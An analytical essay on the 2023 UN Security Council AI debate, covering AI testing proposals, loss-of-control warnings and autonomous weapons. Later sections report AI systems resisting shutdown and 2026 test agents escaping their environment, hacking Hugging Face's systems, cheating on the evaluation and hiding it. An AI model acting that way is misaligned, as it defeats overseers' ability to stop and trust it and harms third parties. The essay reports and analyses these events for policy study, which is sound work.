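The runner-up's method is documented in more detail. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that also beat an expert pilot 5–0. The agent received the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft instead of pixels. A joystick in an Atari game allows at most 18 moves, so a program can score each one, but a plane's controls can take any value within a range. The team therefore used two kinds of network, an "actor" that chose the controls and a "critic" that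 scored the choices. As in the Atari work, they trained the critic on stored experience, using a related equation. But they also had to add a lot of human knowledge. The simulator gave a reward only for holding the opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of the nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, which an untrained agent might never do by luck. The team designed extra rewards for good flying, trained three specialist policies and added another to switch between them.

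The fusion example is the most closely related to the Atari work, since DeepMind did both and the two papers share two authors. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a controller for a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines very hot plasma with magnets. The controller learned in a simulator, again with an actor and a critic, and then ran on a real machine in Switzerland without further training. It set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. This is the most impressive of Clark's examples because it worked on real hardware, but "fusion reactors" overstated the result. The team used one research machine, a conventional controller started each experiment, and the main demonstration lasted about a second. Others have since taken the approach further, including Seo, Kim and colleagues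 (2024) in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*.

The phrase "the same techniques" therefore fits the general approach but not the actual programs, since each move to a new field needed a different algorithm, a good simulator and specialists who knew the subject. This makes the progress look less sudden, but governments still have reason to monitor it. If progress takes years of published work, a government that watches the research can see it coming, as Whittlestone and Clark had argued in 2021. The examples are less relevant to the systems that worried the Council most in 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals, which learned mainly by predicting text, with reinforcement learning as a later refinement.

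### The disputed chip result

Clark's chip example was already disputed when he used it. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could arrange the large blocks on a chip in under six hours, with results as good as or better than those of human designers. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, tried to check this in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. Google had withheld some details as commercially sensitive, so the group built its own version. That version did worse than people using ordinary industry tools, according to The Register (2023), which added that Google had used commercial software to produce a starting layout. In June 2023, a month before the Council met, Markov (2023), a chip-design specialist, published a critique alleging errors in the *Nature* paper's "conduct, analysis and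 reporting".

That September, *Nature* warned readers that critics had questioned the performance claims. It also withdrew an admiring commentary by Andrew Kahng, who had changed his mind. Retraction Watch noted that Kahng had also reviewed the original paper for the journal (*Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, 2023).

Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had skipped the pre-training that lets the method learn from earlier chips, used a twentieth as many experience-gathering processes and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early and tested on unrepresentative designs. Kahng's group responded that nobody outside Google could repeat the pre-training because the company had released neither the data nor the code for it, according to Communications of the ACM. Google says *Nature*'s inquiry ended "entirely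 in our favor", and the journal removed its warning in September 2024. Markov says none of the major concerns has been answered, Data Center Dynamics reported. Google released a pre-trained version in August 2024, and a revised edition of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) takes it into account.

Most of this does not affect Clark's claim that AI could help design chips. Google says it has used the layouts in its own products. The dispute is over whether the method produces better layouts than people using conventional software.

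The dispute is better evidence for Clark's conclusion than for the history he told. Chip layout is a mature field with numerical measures of quality, and the critics had decades of experience in it. They still couldn't settle whether a company's AI worked as advertised, because the company held the data, part of the code and far more computing power. An official checking a claim about a chatbot's safety would be in a weaker position than those critics.

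### Who would do the testing

Clark didn't tell the Council who should run the tests, whether companies would have to take part, or what should happen to a system that failed. His company had been more forthcoming in June, in the response to a US government consultation that it summarised in Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability*. Its main proposals were that:

- governments should pay for research into better evaluations, and NIST should help turn the results into standards;
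- companies should have to disclose how they evaluate their models and what they find, though not always publicly;
- developers should register large training runs confidentially with their own government before starting;
- outside experts should attack a model to look for weaknesses, a practice called red teaming, before its developer may release it;
- a developer whose model crosses a set level of risk without adequate safeguards should halt deployment and notify regulators.

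This goes well beyond the 2021 paper, in which Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test products that any customer could buy and ruled out special access to companies' intellectual property. It is also much more useful than the speech, because a government could write Anthropic's list into law, while the speech's call for "robust and reliable evaluation systems" is too general for anyone to comply with.

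There was a precedent for government testing of AI. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found that their accuracy differed markedly between demographic groups. However, face recognition is much easier to test than a chatbot, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, while most questions people ask a chatbot have no definite right answer to check against.

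DARPA's dogfight was also a government test of AI, although Clark cited it only as an example of what AI could do. The agency set the task, had a university laboratory build the simulator, invited companies to compete and tested the winner against a trained pilot.

### The response in the Chamber

No Council member argued against testing. China came closest to Clark's position when Zhang called for stronger "detection and evaluation of the entire life cycle of AI". The United States pointed to NIST's voluntary guidelines for managing AI risk. Switzerland credited Clark with showing why governments, companies, researchers and civil society needed a common framework. Albania wanted standards for assessing risk and saw a role for the Council in that.

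Russia disagreed with almost everything else said that morning, but it agreed with Clark about the problem. Polyanskiy said that the private sector had always developed digital technology while governments lagged behind in regulating it, and that "that trend must be reversed". But he wanted developers to assess the risks themselves, under national law. The agreement on testing committed governments to little, because a government could support evaluation and still want companies to assess their own systems, or want the results kept from foreigners. Nobody offered to pay for the tests or share the results.

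### Whose interests the rules would serve

Clark warned that without investment in evaluation the world risked "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to supervise it. Sceptics had the same worry about companies like his. Testing costs money, and a firm that has just raised $450 million can afford it more easily than a start-up or a university. The Associated Press report on the speech, as carried by ClickOrlando, included the view that regulation could help rich early leaders and squeeze out smaller rivals. In June AIPGWG's *Recommendations to NTIA on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023), a submission to the same US consultation, had also warned that accountability rules could consolidate the power of established firms, and suggested that government and industry could share the cost.

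Anthropic partly addressed this concern by proposing to exempt models below the risk threshold from the extra requirements and to use public money to develop the tests. But the company also admitted that people with red-teaming skills worked "almost exclusively within private AI labs". A government that wanted to start testing quickly would have to borrow testers from the companies being tested or let those companies design the tests. Clark's self-interest is a good reason to care about who designs the tests, which his speech didn't address. It doesn't make his argument wrong, though, and a regulator with no technical staff is easier to capture than one with its own laboratory.

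In his note on the speech, Clark wrote that many people in AI policy give safety priority over the problem of concentrated power, and that he thought the two were linked. He argued that even if developers "fully 'solved' safety", a failure to deal with concentrated power could cause so much instability that the achievement "may not mean much". He acknowledged that this view was somewhat controversial.

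If he is right, his proposal deals with only half of the problem. A company whose model passes every test still owns it, and can advertise the pass. Clark told the Council that AI should be "a shared endeavour across all parts of society", but under his proposal the same companies would still develop the models. Taxation, competition law or publicly owned computing would affect more directly who holds power, and he mentioned none of them. Anthropic's list did mention competition law, but only in a request that regulators clarify how companies could cooperate on safety without breaking it. Testing can at most remove the companies' information advantage. That would still be useful, because a government can't tax or break up an industry sensibly if it doesn't know what the industry has built.

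### What tests can miss

Clark's point about unpredictability also counts against his proposal. If users keep finding abilities that developers never expected, testers will miss some too. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, often miss important capabilities, and that work on how AI might cause serious harm is still at an early stage.

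The dogfight shows how much a test's result depends on its conditions. Heron's agent always knew exactly where both planes were, which never happens in real combat, as an Air Force weapons school graduate pointed out in Aviation Today (2020). The 5–0 score is therefore strong evidence of the agent's aim and manoeuvring in the simulator, but weak evidence of how it would perform in a real fight.

Tests can provide strong evidence that an AI system is dangerous, but only weak evidence that it is safe. Other fields usually address this problem by continuing to monitor products after approval, as regulators do with medicines. Whittlestone and Clark had proposed similar continuous monitoring of AI systems already in use. In his speech, Clark focused on evaluation and did not mention such monitoring, although it would address his own worry about faults that appear only after release.

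Measurements also can't determine how much risk is acceptable. NIST could report how often face recognition fails for different groups, but whether the police should use it anyway is a political choice. Similarly, Anthropic wanted research to establish the level of risk at which stricter rules apply, but research can only estimate the harm on either side of a threshold, and someone with authority still has to set it.

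Evaluation is essential for rules that depend on a model's abilities, but many useful rules don't need it, so even Clark's limited claim that regulation would start with evaluation is too strong. Without a reliable test of what a model can do, governments can still make companies liable for damage, require them to report accidents or protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic's own register of training runs wouldn't need such a test either.

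### Testing since 2023

Within months, governments began to build the testing capacity that Clark had asked for. Britain turned its Foundation Model Taskforce into an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own institute, within NIST, the same month. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2024, Anthropic voluntarily let the two institutes jointly test an updated Claude model before its release.

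The European Union went further with its AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to evaluate them, using standardised protocols and adversarial testing. Developers do most of this work, although the Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself. A law that California passed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require them to hire an independent auditor.

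In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see far more than the customers described in Clark's 2021 paper. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment more easily than from a legal requirement, and if it also chooses and pays the evaluators, the arrangement will look rather like the industry-funded measurement that the paper warned about.

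Clark's statement that there weren't even best practices is out of date, but his broader complaint still largely applies. Governments now employ testers and some laws require tests, but in July 2026 the UN's scientific panel judged both the methods and the institutions immature. There is still no international agreement on which tests a model must pass. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, urged governments to make companies report their models' capabilities, because otherwise a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous system without officials knowing it existed.

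## Yi Zeng's warning about loss of human control

Zeng spoke after Clark, who had treated AI's unpredictability as a problem that governments could reduce by testing. Zeng gave the starkest warning of the morning, telling the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. No other speaker used the word "extinction". He also said that present AI was not truly intelligent, which is hard to reconcile with his warning.

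### A scientist's "personal view"

Zeng directed the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance at his institute. He also ran the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the Associated Press report carried by ClickOrlando. He had taken public positions on the risks of advanced AI before the July meeting. He had helped draft the Beijing AI Principles, which Chinese research institutes, universities and companies issued in May 2019. The principles called for continued research into the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In May 2023 he had signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

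Zeng told the Council that he was offering "my personal view". Zhang Jun, who spoke for China's government later that morning, talked about keeping AI under control but did not mention extinction.

### What he told the Council

Zeng began with the uses of AI he wanted to see more of. He had looked at projects that apply AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and found that most concerned education and health care, while very few dealt with biodiversity, climate or peace. He wanted people to use AI to spot disinformation and misunderstandings between countries, and to defend computer networks instead of attacking them. His own example was a program that looks for common features among UNESCO World Heritage Sites, to show that cultures are less divided than people think.

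Zeng said that current AI systems, including generative AI, are information-processing tools that "seem intelligent but have no real understanding", so people could not trust them "as responsible agents" in making decisions. He therefore wanted humans to keep control of weapons. He also said that AI should therefore not conduct negotiations between countries, because it could exploit and amplify human weaknesses "such as deception and distrust" and create catastrophic risks.

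Zeng also objected to chatbots that write "I think" and "I suggest". He called this "strange, misleading and even irresponsible" because there is no "I" in an AI model. He had a point, because "I think" sounds like the opinion of someone who has weighed the matter, and a reader may give it more credit than it deserves. But changing the pronoun would help only a little, because a system that wrote "the evidence suggests" could mislead people just as badly.

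Other speakers soon talked about AI systems as if they were people. Switzerland's delegate, Baeriswyl, opened her speech with a robot's prediction that the world would soon see thousands of "robots like me", then quoted with approval Zeng's line that AI should "never, ever pretend to be human". Russia's Polyanskiy read out an AI system's answer to a question about peace and security and concluded that artificial intelligence "agrees with us".

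Finally, Zeng gave two reasons why AI could cause human extinction. People had not yet found a way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and such an AI "would not even know what we mean by humans, death and life". In the long term, people had not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and finding a solution might take decades.

### Danger without understanding

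To kill everyone, an AI system would probably have to overcome years of deliberate resistance in situations that nobody had prepared it for. That would take practical understanding, such as an accurate picture of the world and good predictions of what people will do next. A virus can kill millions of people without understanding anything, and a chess program can beat a grandmaster without understanding what a king is. But no virus has wiped out humanity, partly because people notice epidemics and respond to them.

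The implications of Zeng's warning depend on what he meant by "real understanding". If he meant practical understanding, and current AI lacks it, the near-term risk of extinction is small, unless people use AI as a weapon or let it make decisions that it gets badly wrong. If he meant awareness, or a grasp of what words mean to a person, AI could lack it and still be very capable, so the danger remains. The second reading makes the speech consistent, because a system could be skilled enough to manipulate people and still be unfit to be responsible for their lives if it doesn't understand what a life is. But on that reading, the Council can learn almost nothing about how dangerous a system is from its lack of understanding.

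Zeng's argument shows that a human must take responsibility for a decision, but it doesn't settle whether an AI system's advice is reliable enough to use in making that decision. Clark's tests are a better way to find out. People rely on autopilots, which understand nothing, because engineers have tested them for decades and know how they behave.

The weakest part of the speech is the step from AI exploiting human weaknesses to human extinction. Zeng's remarks on diplomacy suggest one route, in which automated advisers or negotiators deepen the suspicion between nuclear powers until one starts a war. He didn't spell this out, and he didn't say how likely he thought extinction was or what a defence against manipulation would look like. He said the risk existed "simply because" people had no protection, but people have never had complete protection from swindlers or propagandists either. AI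 could manipulate far more people at once, which is a good reason to worry about it, but people's lack of protection doesn't show how much harm AI will do. A policy brief from the United Nations University makes the more modest and more defensible claim that deception by AI can lead to loss of control and to large social and political disruption.

His long-term argument is stronger, because it holds whether or not AI understands people. A superintelligence might know exactly what death is and still have no reason to prevent it. AI researchers call this the alignment problem, the problem of making a system pursue the goals people want. But the argument assumes that someone will build a superintelligence, and in 2023 experts disagreed about whether and when that would happen.

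Zeng suggested an unusual remedy. He said his team's preliminary research indicated that people might need to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment, which could require decisions by the whole human species. He didn't explain how this would reduce the risk. He may have meant that a superintelligence would learn from human conduct how the strong treat the weak. But a machine could learn this without applying it to humans, and changing the conduct of eight billion people looks harder than improving how a few companies train their models.

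The two arguments also point to different remedies. Teaching AI more should help if it is dangerous because it doesn't know what death is, but could make it more dangerous if the problem is that it has no reason to care. The UN's scientific panel later drew much the same distinction, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. It said that mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge usually become rarer as a system improves. But when a capable system consistently works towards a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, better planning "can instead strengthen the unwanted behavior".

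### Two versions of the warning

Zeng published his briefing as *AI for the good of international peace and security* the day after the meeting (Zeng, 2023). Most of it closely matches the UN Security Council's record, but the extinction passage differs in ways that affect the argument.

The published text describes the risk of AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind", but the official record does not include "replacing". The word adds a separate idea, that AI might take humanity's place, which neither version explains. The published text is easier to follow because it gives human weakness as the reason for the short-term risk and superintelligence's lack of a motive as the reason for the long-term risk. The record gives human weakness as the reason for both, then adds the lack of a motive.

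The record refers only to "the possibility that AI can exploit human weaknesses", while Zeng's text has "AI's utilization on human weakness", which could describe something already happening. The UN's own summary of the meeting quotes him as saying "AI's utilization of human weakness", so it is likely that he said something close to his written text and that the record's editors made it slightly more cautious when they tidied his English.

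The record is fuller on diplomacy, though, than the published text, which says only that automating negotiations could be catastrophic. The record also includes Zeng's explanation about deception and distrust, which is the closest he came to describing how a catastrophe might start.

### What governments said about the same danger

Guterres had already mentioned "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", but he attributed the warning to the people who create AI. Albania's Hoxha likewise said that others, whom he called "more alarmist", had warned of risks to civilisation. But he took seriously one of their reasons, which Clark had also given, that even the designers of AI models often don't fully understand them. This is a good reason for caution, but designers who can't explain a system may still be able to switch it off.

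Ecuador's Pérez Loose was the only delegate to name the alignment problem. He described it as how to ensure that "AI's discoveries will serve us rather than destroy us", and said that Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann had asked themselves the same question. But the nuclear scientists worried about a different danger, that governments would misuse a discovery. Alignment is about whether an AI system will do what its users want, and it would remain a problem even if every government had good intentions.

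China was the only permanent member to speak of AI in general escaping human control. Zhang wanted to prevent the technology "from running away from us like a wild horse" and to ensure that humankind could "press the pause button at critical moments". He asked for the ability to pause, but did not propose a pause in development. He also didn't say who would decide on a pause, or whether it would apply to one faulty system or a whole line of research.

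Stopping one AI system is easier than pausing research, but the operator must notice the problem in time and reach every copy, and the system must not interfere. Reaching every copy is practically impossible if the model can be freely downloaded. A pause in research would require an agreement among rival companies and states that each could verify. Zhang's call for evaluation throughout a system's life would help operators stop a system. On a pause, he went no further than asking leading companies to avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences.

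### Mozambique's conditional treaty

Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Gonçalves, took loss of control more seriously than any other delegate. He said AI was advancing so fast that people feared it "may no longer be safely controllable", and that this caution was warranted. He compared the situation to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Yet the treaty he proposed would wait for "credible evidence" of an existential risk.

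The evidence would be hard to recognise, so waiting for it is a less reasonable compromise between ignoring the danger and regulating on a guess than it sounds. Nobody could learn from an extinction after it happened, so the evidence would have to be indirect, such as a system evading its controls during a test. Governments would disagree about whether a given incident was enough, and Gonçalves named no one to decide. Negotiations would also take time. The treaty banning chemical weapons took more than a decade to negotiate, even though states had been using such weapons since the First World War.

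Gonçalves may also have met part of his own condition. Earlier in the speech he said that certain models had shown capabilities beyond "the understanding and control of their creators", with a potential for catastrophe. If that was true, it is unclear what further evidence he was waiting for. But he overstated when he said that AI models had become "self-programming machines" in a continuous loop of self-improvement. In 2023 people still chose the data, ran the training and decided when to build the next version. Three years later, The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* still reported warnings that self-improvement might come soon.

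### What happened after 2023

Guterres appointed Zeng to his High-level Advisory Body in October 2023. In 2025 Zeng and his colleagues proposed "super co-alignment", in which people would supervise advanced AI from outside and keep the final decision. Researchers would also try to give the AI self-awareness and empathy, so that it would care about human welfare without being told to. This was an attempt to supply the reason to protect humans that Zeng had told the Council was missing. It was also a change of emphasis, since he had objected that there was no "I" in an AI model and now wanted researchers to build something like one. The two positions are compatible, because pretending to have a self is different from having one, but it would be hard to tell which a given system was doing.

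The evidence on loss of control also grew. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 found that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down. The panel wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". (An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, while a chatbot mainly answers questions.) Such resistance is a direct problem for Zhang's pause button, which is useful only if people can use it to stop the system.

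In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the case in its first thematic brief, which it summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that three conditions for loss of control had come together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The goal was to cheat on the evaluation. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and concealed their attempts to cheat.

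Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue instead that the incident was mainly a failure of corporate oversight, and that by stressing loss of control the panel turned a company's misconduct into a technical mystery and sidelined ordinary legal liability. They are right that OpenAI was responsible for its own test, and the panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. But better security would only have contained the agents. Poor security doesn't explain why they pursued a goal that nobody had given them. A company can be liable for a system and also not know how to align it.

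The incident gives Zeng's argument limited support. It shows that AI can do damage whether or not it really understands anything. But the agents mainly exploited weaknesses in computer security, whereas Zeng had warned about weaknesses in human psychology. People also stopped the agents, and the episode did not come close to threatening human survival. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty about this as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

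Officials had also become more willing to discuss the subject. On 23 September 2026 France convened a Security Council meeting on AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls it the Council's first meeting focused specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Days earlier Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, this time speaking for himself. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that at the Council meeting Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei all raised the need to keep AI under human control.

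The phrase "pause button" also came back. According to Shang and Tan's report for Xinhua's Chinese service, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to press it. He meant halting development, which is more than Zhang had asked for. Kratsios also said that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". In 2023, Albania had used the same lack of understanding as an argument for safeguards.

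Mozambique's treaty had not come about, but 22 countries moved towards a version of it that week. Led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, they declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". Guterres drew attention to their call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed", dpa-AFX reported. Like Gonçalves, these countries wanted certain evidence to trigger action by governments. Their approach is better than his because the institution would exist before the trigger, and because tests can show that a model has crossed a capability threshold but not that it is an existential risk. However, the declaration did not create an institution, and 22 countries are a small part of the UN's membership.

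### The proposal for a working group

Zeng's only request was that the Council consider forming a working group on AI for peace and security, which would study near-term and long-term challenges and help members make decisions. He thought that work "at the expert level" would be more flexible and scientific, and that experts would find it easier to agree.

The Council already had working groups, for example on peacekeeping and on children in armed conflict, in which diplomats from all fifteen members decide by consensus. UN diplomats often call the junior colleagues who do this work "experts", but Zeng evidently had scientists in mind, since he spoke of reaching consensus "from a scientific and technical point of view". A group of scientists would have been new for the Council and would have addressed a weakness, since most delegates had no independent way to judge Clark's claims or Zeng's.

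The hope that experts would agree more easily was somewhat optimistic. Scientists can often settle what a system did in a test, but they disagree much more about what the result means for the future, as the dispute over the Hugging Face brief shows. A working group could still have been useful by telling members which claims were well established. It would also have been cheap and required no treaty.

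None of the fifteen members took up the suggestion. Zhang came closest, saying that the Council "could conduct in-depth studies" of how AI affects conflicts, but he didn't say who would carry them out. Switzerland and Malta wanted the Council to monitor AI but didn't propose a body to do it either. Russia said that duplicating the work of existing specialised groups would be counterproductive.

In September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* found that the Council had debated AI repeatedly but still lacked "structured access to technical expertise" on its risks. It said the permanent members did not agree enough to create a dedicated subsidiary body, and it recommended more modest steps, such as regular briefings on AI and better use of the experts the Council already had. The Council had held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI on 2 September, and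 France brought in Bengio and the company heads three weeks later, but members hear from scientists in this way only when someone invites them.

The General Assembly's scientific panel is the closest equivalent to Zeng's group. On 24 November 2026 Guterres told a Security Council debate that the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the same speech he warned about AI in targeting and in nuclear command, which are outside the panel's mandate.

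## Autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons

By July 2023, diplomats in Geneva had been discussing autonomous weapons for nine years. Guterres told the Council that governments should conclude a treaty on these weapons by 2026, his only request that morning with a deadline. He also urged governments to agree that people must always keep control of nuclear weapons. States missed the treaty deadline, but the United States and China later moved towards accepting the principle of human control over nuclear weapons.

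### The talks in Geneva

Once someone switches on an autonomous weapon, its sensors and software select a target and attack it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or where or when. Many military drones are not autonomous in this sense, because a pilot steers them remotely and decides when to fire. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI, only sensors and a fixed description of the target.

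Armies want autonomous weapons because they keep soldiers out of danger and react faster than people can, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. Critics doubt that a machine could obey the laws of war. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions to spare civilians. Image recognition may well become good at telling a fighter with a bazooka from a civilian with a broom, the newspaper's example. Proportionality looks harder to program, because armies have no agreed formula for weighing a bridge against the lives of the people crossing it.

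The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its detailed rules are in protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and states choose which protocols to join. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent for campaigners, because governments banned the weapon before it came into general use. But many more generals think they need autonomy than thought they needed blinding lasers.

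CCW members held three meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, then set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the members endorsed the group's eleven guiding principles. These affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and advise states to consider the risk of terrorists acquiring the weapons and policymakers not to treat them as people. At the Council meeting, Brazil quoted the most important principle, that humans must stay responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States could agree on this fairly easily because it makes humans answerable for a weapon without specifying how much control they must have over it.

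Progress since then has been slow because the CCW works by consensus, which in effect gives each of its 128 members a veto, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. At the review conference of December 2021, a majority wanted curbs for the first time, as The Seattle Times reported, but the meeting produced only a vague statement about considering possible measures. The Japan Times (2021) named Japan and the United States among the states that had blocked binding rules. By 2025 members seemed to have trouble finding anyone to chair the next review conference, according to the *CCW Report* (2025), a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

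The case for consensus is that rules the leading military powers reject would not restrict the most advanced weapons, and the CCW is one of the few places where those powers discuss the subject with their critics. But a state doesn't have to join a protocol it dislikes, and when it refuses consensus, it also stops other states from using the convention to make rules for themselves. Governments that had lost patience with the CCW negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines outside it, and the ban took effect without the United States, Russia or China.

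### The treaty Guterres asked for

Guterres told the Council that his New Agenda for Peace would call for states to finish negotiating "a legally binding instrument" by 2026. The instrument would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that "function without human control or oversight, and which cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law, according to the Security Council's record.

Guterres's ban is much narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons. Many warships, for example, carry guns that can automatically track and shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. A total ban would cover these guns, since they select and attack targets by themselves. Guterres's ban would not, because the crew supervises the guns and can stop them, the targets are missiles, and there are usually few civilians nearby.

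The wording is still ambiguous. Read literally, it bans a weapon only if nobody controls or oversees it and nobody can use it lawfully. Such a ban would add little, because humanitarian law already forbids armies to use weapons that cannot comply with it. Governments reaffirmed this for autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

On the other reading, the second test explains the first, and weapons outside human control are unlawful because humans do not control them. That would be a real change, because a government could no longer defend such a weapon by arguing that its software was accurate enough. Guterres probably meant this, since earlier in the speech he had endorsed prohibiting "lethal autonomous weapons without human control" and added no second test.

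The New Agenda for Peace went further than the Secretary-General's summary of it in the Chamber, as it also called for regulation of all autonomous weapons that it did not propose to ban. The General Assembly later referred to this combination of a ban and regulation as a "two-tier approach". The approach makes sense because an outright ban works only for clear cases. For the remaining weapons, states could limit where an army uses them, for how long and against what kinds of target.

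The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, instead wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. A rule about targeting people would be somewhat easier to apply than a rule about control, since engineers can examine what a weapon's software is programmed to target. They would have to keep checking, though, because an army could change the target with an update.

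### What Council members wanted

Eleven of the fifteen members either took a position on autonomous or AI-enabled weapons or raised questions about them. Albania listed autonomous weapons among the possible misuses of AI but proposed no specific rules for them. Gabon, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates did not discuss them.

| Member | What it told the Council | Form of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | States should prohibit these weapons where they can't ensure sufficient human control and respect for humanitarian law | Prohibition |
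| Malta | States should ban lethal autonomous weapons "currently exploiting AI" and regulate weapons that fully respect the law | Prohibition and regulation |
| Switzerland | It supported UN work to develop "prohibitions and restrictions" | Prohibition and regulation |
| Brazil | "Meaningful human control" should guide military AI, and states should move swiftly | "Robust norms" |
| France | The CCW expert group should develop a framework | Not specified |
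| Japan | It would contribute to international rule-making in the CCW | Not specified |
| United States | All states should endorse its political declaration on military AI | Non-binding |
| China | States should ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur" | Not specified |
| Russia | The subject belongs to the CCW and its expert group | No new rules proposed |
| Ghana | States should share information about AI-enabled systems and notify one another | Voluntary |
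| United Kingdom | AI raises moral questions about accountability for lethal decisions | No position on a ban |

Ecuador's and Malta's positions were closest to Guterres's. Ecuador's proposed prohibition was conditional, like his, but its delegate also said the country rejected "the militarization or placement of AI weapons", which sounds much broader. Malta argued that machines can't make human-like decisions about distinction, proportionality and precaution. If so, it is odd to limit the ban to weapons that use AI, because a weapon with a simple sensor is even less able to make those decisions.

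The US declaration was the most developed alternative to a treaty. Bonnie Jenkins, a US under secretary of state, had presented it in February 2023 at a summit on military AI in The Hague. It called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons that use AI, according to iTnews' *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*. Human Rights Watch challenged the United States to define "appropriate". Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, called the proposal a "missed opportunity" for leadership.

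Both objections are fair. One government could take "appropriate" to mean that an officer approves every strike, and another that an official approves the weapon once, before the army buys it. In the Chamber, DeLaurentis stressed that military AI must be "accountable to a human chain of command". But accountability doesn't guarantee control, because a court can punish a commander for an attack that nobody could have stopped. The advantage of a declaration is that states can adopt it quickly. More than fifty states, though not China or Russia, had endorsed this one by the end of 2024, and it could encourage good testing and training habits among them.

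China's position was less strict than it sounded. In a 2018 paper for the CCW expert group, it had defined lethal autonomous weapons so narrowly that a system qualified only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. Hardly any army would want such weapons, so China could support a ban on them and go on developing others. Zhang also asked states not to use AI to seek "military hegemony". China's representative at the Hague summit had used similar language in February, after the United States presented its framework.

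Agyeman of Ghana gave the best account of why states would build autonomous weapons even if they all disliked the result. He accepted that a government might want to reduce its own casualties, but said that rivals would then work to cancel out the advantage, as they had with nuclear weapons. He proposed that states exchange information about their AI-enabled systems and policies to avoid an unintended war. This would not stop anyone from building the weapons, but it is still useful because rivals can accept it without trusting each other much. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of certain missile launches. No other member took up Agyeman's proposal.

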